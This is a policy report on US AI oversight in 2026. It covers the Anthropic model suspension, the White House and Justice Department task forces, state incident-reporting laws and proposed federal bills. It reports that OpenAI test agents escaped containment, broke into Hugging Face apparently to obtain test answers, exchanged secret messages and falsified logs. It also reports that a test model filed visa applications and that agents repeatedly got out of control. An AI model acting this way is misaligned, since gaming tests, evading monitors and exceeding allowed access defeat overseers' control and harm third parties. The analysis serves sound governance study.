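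The national security memorandum requires AI systems that the security agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable, which protects the government as a customer. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force took up both biosecurity and control of models, although it began by commissioning a report.

### The order to suspend Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. It offered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a more limited group. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to block every foreign national from using either model, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The ban applied in the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

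Anthropic said the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that might let people use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department under its export-control powers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

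Export law can apply to people inside the country. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. Commerce can also notify a single company in writing that a particular transaction needs a licence. The government did not publish the directive, which by Anthropic's account cited only "national security authorities", so outsiders could not tell which provision it rested on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examines the possibilities.

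The export lawyer Loveless (2026) set out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and they are meant for things with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. One difficulty is that Anthropic's customers send questions to a model on its computers and never get a copy of the model. Commerce has advised that letting a foreigner run software remotely does not by itself export the software. The government might respond that the model's answers can contain controlled technology, such as a working method of attack.

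The directive was also poorly matched to the danger. It targeted foreigners, but an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal. The suspension protected against both only because Anthropic could not quickly separate its customers by nationality and chose to shut everyone out.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts (Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*). That objection is reasonable even if officials were right about the jailbreak, because the company could not correct a technical mistake it had not seen in writing, and other developers could not learn what would have satisfied the government.

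On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). The suspension had lasted 18 days.

The directive was consistent with Executive Order 14409, which says that its section on frontier models creates no licensing requirement but does not stop an agency from imposing one under another law. Even so, the suspension changes the risks developers weigh when deciding whether to share models voluntarily. Sharing a model with the NSA gives the government information it could use to suspend the model, but a developer that stays out may face a directive later with no chance to fix the problem first. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted before the suspension that companies would keep the government's rewards and punishments in mind, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the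 company refused to offer its models for "all lawful purposes".

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". He describes the accord as "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force later.

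*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, lists four layers of oversight that each company promised: strong internal controls to monitor what its AI can do, an internal team for the work, cooperation with outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Large companies check their accounts in a similar way, but the law requires those accounts to be audited, a public board inspects the auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish companies that mislead investors.

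On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates. By the end of 2026, each company should have formed its team, hired an auditor and announced how it would check that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, but a committee that meets before its company has finished the standards will have little to review.

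### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part.

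| Official | Main post | Role in the Force's work |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair; runs the working group on the accord with Cairncross |
| Emil Michael | Defence undersecretary and Pentagon technology chief | Vice chair; builds a system for companies to report incidents |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | One of the four leaders |
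| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Runs the working group on the accord with Clayton |

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI's rapid development. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

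At the meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber-security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". It also decided to form a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that would include the Justice Department and the FTC. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account.

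Michael's reporting system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned developers not to report incidents late, correct them poorly or avoid responsibility for them. The warning did not create a legal duty to notify anyone. Some state laws do impose such a duty, but they specify who receives the reports.

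The Force is a coordinating body. Clayton cannot fine a developer or order it to delay a release, although his colleagues run organisations with their own powers. The Force's influence depends on the president's interest, as the influence of the White House pandemic offices did. Trump's interest was high in the autumn of 2026, but he wants the Force both to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the public from it, a form of dual mandate in which the two aims conflict.

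Kupor expressed both aims in a television interview on 12 October. He said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work, and suggested that officials could check the findings of outside auditors. He also opposed slowing AI development in general, because other countries would carry on (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Before joining the government, he was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in AI companies.

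Choosing the intelligence director as chair treats AI mainly as a security problem, although Ferguson, as one of the leaders, can represent consumer protection. After the Homeland Security merger, the Coast Guard gave less priority to safety and more to security. The same could happen at the FTC, though the risk is smaller because it remains a separate agency with its own law. But if most of its AI specialists spend 2027 on rogue agents and foreign hackers, fewer will be available for cases like Rite Aid's.

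### The Justice Department task force

The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, based on a memorandum of 13 October. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead the task force and report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its members come from several parts of the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division.

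The task force has six functions, which the National Law Review (2026) sets out:

- organise criminal and civil enforcement that involves AI;
- keep investigations in different offices from interfering with one another;
- recommend which kinds of misuse to pursue first;
- act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force;
- coordinate the civil lawsuits that the department itself brings, and absorb an AI task force announced in January;
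- write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance, and advise on new laws.

The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI case and before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to let it veto a case. Still, the law firm writing in the National Law Review expected the extra step to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue for leniency.

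The department has much stronger powers than the Super Intelligence Force, because prosecutors can obtain search warrants and send people to prison. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, prosecutors can apply the ordinary hacking and fraud laws. But they would have difficulty bringing a case if an AI agent broke into a company during a test without anyone intending it, because the main federal hacking law generally requires that a person acted intentionally or knowingly.

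Kupor has said the Force will rely on existing criminal and civil law, enforced by the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Legal experts doubt that this will be easy, because legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. A victim can sue a developer for negligence, but product-liability claims usually require an injury or damaged property, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The FTC and the SEC could act if the developer misled customers or investors about its safeguards. Developers are therefore likely to be easier to punish under existing law for false promises about containment than for poor containment alone.

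### The next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Early counts gave them at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Novak expected the new majorities to start investigations that could make AI companies regret their closeness to Trump. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the Anthropic directive, the instructions to CAISI and the results of classified tests, though the administration may resist.

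The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider whether to keep testing voluntary or require it before release. A law requiring it would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. When Novak wrote, two Senate races and 25 House races were still undecided. Even if Democrats had won them all, they would have had 56 senators and 277 representatives, short of the 67 and 290 needed for an override if every member votes.

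## AI in the American states: who receives incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. California's reports go to its disaster agency and New York's to its financial regulator. Illinois's go to both its attorney general and a combined emergency and homeland security agency. No federal law requires such reports.

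California was the first state to act. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to describe the new law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The law is meant to gather evidence for later rules, so its usefulness depends largely on what companies have to report.

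### What the three laws cover

All three laws use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of it, will materially contribute to one very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that does one of three things:

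- helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyber-attack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The exclusions listed in a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis include lawful activity by the federal government and model answers containing information that is publicly available elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

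The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. In California and New York, the strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that a large developer in California must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report its risk assessments when it releases a model.

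| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

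If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California and Illinois cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours. That warning goes to whichever police or public safety agency has jurisdiction, so the usual recipient may not be the first to hear.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

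### Why an emergency agency and a financial regulator

Both states changed their choice of who receives incident reports. In July 2025, the draft of SB 53 would have sent them to California's attorney general, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis. New York's original bill named the attorney general and the state's emergency services division as recipients, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

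Cal OES probably appealed to California's legislators because it already handles emergencies of every kind and has a homeland security division. It also runs a cybersecurity centre, and the centre's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, now includes the agency's information on SB 53. If an AI agent attacked a water company, Cal OES could warn other utilities and coordinate help. A company may also speak more freely to an emergency planner than to the attorney general, who could sue it.

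But Cal OES has little power over developers. SB 53 does not let it fine a company, widen the definition of an incident or order a change to a model, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. FEMA can pass its findings on nuclear emergency plans to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but California has no equivalent regulator for AI to act on the reports Cal OES receives.

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Since 2017 it has required them to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it is used to questioning large companies about their security. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can write rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department and pay a share of its costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.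 The office's funding should therefore be steadier than that of an agency that relies on the state budget. But bank examiners do not normally know how to test whether a model has deceived its monitors, and the department does not run emergency responses.

The Illinois agency has some experience with hazardous technology because it took over the state's nuclear safety department in 2003. But its engineers' expertise is in reactors, so it too will need AI specialists. All three states must compete for these specialists with the companies they oversee. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Cal OES, while two other contributors have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

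### Where everyday harms go

Other state bodies deal with most complaints about AI.

| Harm | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data | Privacy Protection Agency; attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Discrimination | Civil Rights Department | Division of Human Rights | Department of Human Rights |
| Deceptive or unfair business | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

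State attorneys general do much of this work. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and gave adults dangerous medical advice. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been building AI expertise within his office, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

Suppose an AI agent deceives its developer's monitors during a test, breaks into an online shop and copies the personal details of 40,000 Californians. If the developer decides this is a critical safety incident, it has 15 days to tell Cal OES. It must give the date, its reasons for thinking the incident qualifies and what the statute calls a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether internal use of the model was involved. Cal OES may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government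 or "appropriate" state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but it doesn't have to.

Meanwhile, the shop must notify its customers and, because the breach affects more than 500 Californians, send the attorney general a copy of the notice. The shop may not know that an AI agent was responsible. Unless Cal OES forwards the developer's report, the attorney general could investigate the breach as an ordinary data theft, without knowing that an AI agent was involved. Illinois reduces that risk by having incident reports sent to its attorney general from the start.

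This channel would not cover a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, since the tool neither injures anyone nor deceives its developer. Applicants would instead complain to the state's civil rights agency, as they would about a biased manager.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off and the agents confined to an isolated environment. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to obtain the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

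Only California's law was in force. If it had required OpenAI to file a report, with the deadline counted from the day of that announcement, the report would have been due on 5 August, or on 24 July under a 72-hour rule.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or the damage described in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the break-in caused no such harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

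Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet any one of that category's conditions, but probably not all of them. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not invited them to deceive it or attack a real company. In July, they noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The last condition seemed hardest to meet because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

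At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. At the end of August, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This evidence makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when Snow spoke. The question of catastrophic risk remains open, and under SB 53 Cal OES cannot settle it by writing a clearer rule.

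This reporting duty is poorly designed. A company has to work out whether its model was deceptive and whether the danger has grown before it knows if it must report, but the report should help the state answer those questions. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It is reasonable to exclude a stolen laptop, but less reasonable to exclude an attack on another company by hundreds of agents acting without instructions.

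Through another SB 53 channel, which was open in July, large developers must send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena warn that a law rewards companies for assessing less if it requires them to report assessments without specifying how thorough those assessments must be.

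Little is publicly known about what developers have reported. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and Cal OES will not start publishing anonymised annual totals until 2027. OpenAI did report the break-in to the European Union's AI Office. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

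### What the attorneys general found

The attorneys general, who handle everyday enforcement, reacted more forcefully than the emergency agency. In August a coalition of them told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026). Bonta served an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had escaped.

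The complaint also says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyber-attacks, but the figure is far larger than any that SB 53's incident channel had made public. Bonta says OpenAI is still withholding details. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims.

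The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might instead count something else, such as the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct and a judge to order changes in how the company tests models, and these remedies could matter more than the penalties.

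SB 53 might have offered another route, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. According to Fortune, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated this requirement when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Repairs and audits

In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description would cover the Hugging Face break-in without proof of deception. Arnold and Llerena would go further and let agencies refine the reporting rules and investigate. To limit the burden on companies, they suggest a brief first notice, then a full account after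 the company has dealt with the incident.

Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. It might have, but the bill also required an incident to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument. The bill's audits would more clearly have helped. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. They looked at 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked.

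Illinois is the first state to require outside safety audits. Developers must send redacted audit reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California followed in September 2026 with two auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. As first proposed, AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with a state agency that also took complaints about them, and SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies that could certify models. Neither original version would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor.

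### One national rule

Developers and their investors prefer one federal law to many state laws. They argue that a company selling the same model everywhere gains nothing from 50 sets of rules, and that smaller firms can least afford the lawyers. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to stop states from regulating AI, has called a patchwork of standards "cataclysmic" and says it would weaken the country against China.

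Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have made little progress so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed putting a similar ban in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Bonta Sounds Alarm* (2025). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but the Justice Department then formed a group to challenge them in court. By July 2026 members of both parties had drafted a Great American AI Act, which would require developers of leading models to disclose risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

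The states reply that there is no federal law to defer to. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling the states to do nothing either. He has also said SB 53 would make a good national standard.

The patchwork of state laws is less of a burden for incident reporting than Cruz suggests. The three laws share a definition and require the same four pieces of information, so a developer could write one report and send it to four offices within 72 hours. New York's office can also accept federal rules as an alternative reporting standard, according to Davis Polk. Cruz's complaint is stronger for audits, where states could require different tests of the same model.

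A stronger reason for a federal role, as Arnold and Llerena point out, is that states lack the intelligence and technical staff to judge threats to national security. They also find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. A warning about an unreleased model could therefore reach an emergency agency in Illinois but never reach the federal officials best able to assess it.

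## Proposals for dividing responsibility for AI

On 16 April 2024, seventeen months before California adopted SB 53, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of frontier models. King's office called the plan the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI (*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024). Later plans disagree about which harms to cover, what officials may order and which organisation should hold the power.

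### Four risks and four possible hosts

In the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), senators proposed limiting new oversight to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. According to the text in AGORA, the rules would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those fields, with controls at three stages.

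- Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and check who their customers were.
- Developers would notify the oversight body before training a model, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft.
- Developers would need a licence before release. Examiners could judge only the safeguards against the four threats, and could restrict a riskier model to vetted customers.

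Under this division, a model that discriminated against job applicants could still get a licence, and the agencies that enforce civil rights law would deal with the bias.

The senators left the choice of host open and gave a reason for each of four candidates. Each also has a likely difficulty.

| Possible host | Senators' reason | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinating body like the committee that reviews foreign investment | It could draw on specialists in several agencies | Its members would answer first to their own agencies |
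| Commerce Department | It has NIST and the bureau that runs export controls | It also promotes American industry, which creates a dual mandate |
| Energy Department | It has supercomputers, national laboratories and experience with secrets | It has little experience of regulating software companies |
| A new agency | The risks do not fit any existing agency | It would have to recruit everyone and could take years to start work |

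In late 2024, the four senators and a fifth, Maggie Hassan, chose the Department of Commerce to house an AI oversight office. Their bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office there, led by a Senate-confirmed official, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. Congress did not pass the bill.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about uncontrollable AI, thought the four threats were too narrow. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that a system its developers cannot control could cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well. The cyber-attack on Hugging Face two years later supports that objection. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company, so training them to refuse criminals' requests would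 not have prevented it.

### Compulsory tests in the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for AI models. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part. On request, developers would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its output. Releasing a model without taking part would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

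Developers would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. If testers found that a model could help design a nerve agent, they would report this and recommend precautions, but the developer could still release the model the next day. The bill would mainly gather evidence for a later law. The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The options the department prepared could include nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely.

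The bill covers much more than the 2024 framework. Its "adverse AI incidents" include significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, so the department that builds nuclear weapons would also study AI's effect on wages. Its definition of loss of control includes any behaviour contrary to instructions, which would technically cover a chatbot that answered in French when told to use English.

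The Energy Department is well suited to part of this work. Its laboratories already know how to keep secrets, and its weapons scientists can judge whether a model's answers about a nuclear device are dangerous. They have no similar advantage in judging AI's effects on wages or civil liberties. The laboratories also use commercial models, so the department would be testing its own suppliers.

### The drafts of 2026

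The number of proposals grew quickly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. None had become law by the start of December.

| Proposal | Host | What it covers | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Suspend development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Catastrophic incidents involving the largest commercial systems | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
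| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce | Catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models | Ask a federal judge to halt a model |
| Cantwell framework | NIST, for standards | Catastrophic harm, plus decisions about jobs, health care and credit | Require audits before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency | Superintelligence and other advanced AI | Pause development until the agency exists |
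| National AI Charter Act | A new authority, with Congress approving the largest companies | AI companies as a whole | Refuse a company the right to operate |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Larger developers would have greater duties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Private verifiers licensed by the government would carry out audits. The Commerce Department could suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)).

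Commerce would learn about many more incidents than it could act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an online forum, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident, including losing control of a model, require no harm. Developers would therefore probably have to report an escape like the one in July, which California's law did not clearly require. But an emergency order depends on a "present or impending" catastrophe. If agents kept breaking into companies without doing enormous damage, Commerce might receive more and more reports and have no power under the bill to stop the break-ins.

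A second forum commentary, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the duties the bill would give this government office: licensing verifiers, reading confidential reports, revising thresholds, collecting fees and advising on emergency orders. According to the commentary, the bill does little to set up the office itself.

That matters more because the bill would displace state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have done so for three years. If Congress overrode California's reporting rules before Commerce had staffed its office, the reports might go unread for a time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that in November Trahan proposed keeping stricter state laws in force, but that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

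The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would use the Department of Homeland Security instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it might not have covered the July attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The attack began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model.

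Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a near-term risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this change, since Commerce made it withdraw two models in June without publishing the reasons. A court hearing would address that complaint and could be quick, because judges can issue temporary orders within days. A more doubtful provision would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, even if Commerce missed the danger.

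Some Democrats would cover catastrophic risks and everyday harms in the same law. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework combines NIST standards for catastrophic risks with human oversight of decisions about employment, health care and credit, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan goes much further, and would also give unions and public-interest advocates seats on company boards and stop one company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan does not define an "AI company". A bank that writes its own lending software might therefore need a charter. An authority responsible for labour relations, competition and model safety could also easily neglect the least visible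 of them.

The choice of host also affects which members of Congress oversee the work. The Kill Switch bill went to the House Homeland Security Committee, while reports under the FRONTIER Act would go to the commerce committees. Lau and colleagues cite reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. Committees similarly defended their jurisdictions when Congress created the Department of Homeland Security.

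### A licensing regulator

ControlAI, a campaign group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, wants each country to create an independent regulator to license powerful AI. It argues that the commitments companies made around the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023, are still voluntary and that national laws lack enforceable rules.

Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Suppose officials examine 20 models and cannot tell whether five of them are safe. If the law allows only emergency orders, all five go on sale because the government cannot show that they are dangerous. Licensing would keep each of the five off the market until its developer showed that it was safe. That delay is very valuable if one of them could cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, customers lose useful products without any benefit, and the regulator may never find out that it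 was too cautious.

The regulator would also need a standard of proof. Britain's AI Security Institute has said there is no reliable evidence that existing safety methods will work on much more powerful systems. If the regulator took this literally, it would refuse every application for such a system, which some of ControlAI's supporters might welcome. Otherwise it would have to accept weaker evidence and could give the public false confidence. President Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner showed that a regulator's independence is also hard to guarantee.

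### Supervision of firms and of the whole system

Financial regulation offers a way to divide the work by the kind of failure. Until 2013, Britain's Financial Services Authority oversaw both banks' soundness and their treatment of customers. In its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the authority acknowledged that only one of the 61 major topics its board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned banks' soundness. Complaints about mis-selling arrived every week, but no large bank had failed for a long time.

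Parliament split financial regulation among three bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority checks that each bank has enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees how banks treat customers. A committee at the Bank of England looks for dangers to the whole financial system and can give directions to the other two.

The committee exists because banks can each look safe while the system is fragile. If ten banks own the same kind of bond and one sells to protect itself, the price falls, and the other nine may have to sell too. AI developers can also share weaknesses. Suppose five developers confine their agents with software that has a 1% chance each year of containing a serious flaw. The chance that all five are exposed in the same year is 1 in 10 billion if each writes its own software, but 1 in 100 if they all use the same program. An inspector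 who visited only one developer would find a 1% risk in either case.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the system-wide part of this arrangement to models that developers use internally. The proposal's two layers do not match the British division between firms, customers and the system. In the layer that handles warnings, company staff, outside testers and others would report dangerous abilities, thefts and signs of lost control to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to standing groups of specialists with response plans ready. The coordinator could notice, for instance, that the same jailbreak worked at two companies.

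The other layer sets safety requirements, much as a bank with riskier loans must hold more capital. The central measure multiplies a model's training computation by two scores between 0 and 1, for how independently it acts and how many systems it can reach:

ECAR = C × A × R

A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that scores 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach would have a value of 4 × 10²⁵. A high value, too little testing or inconsistent behaviour under pressure would each lead to tighter network isolation, more audits or slower deployment. Requirements would also tighten when AI abilities were advancing quickly across the industry, to discourage a race.

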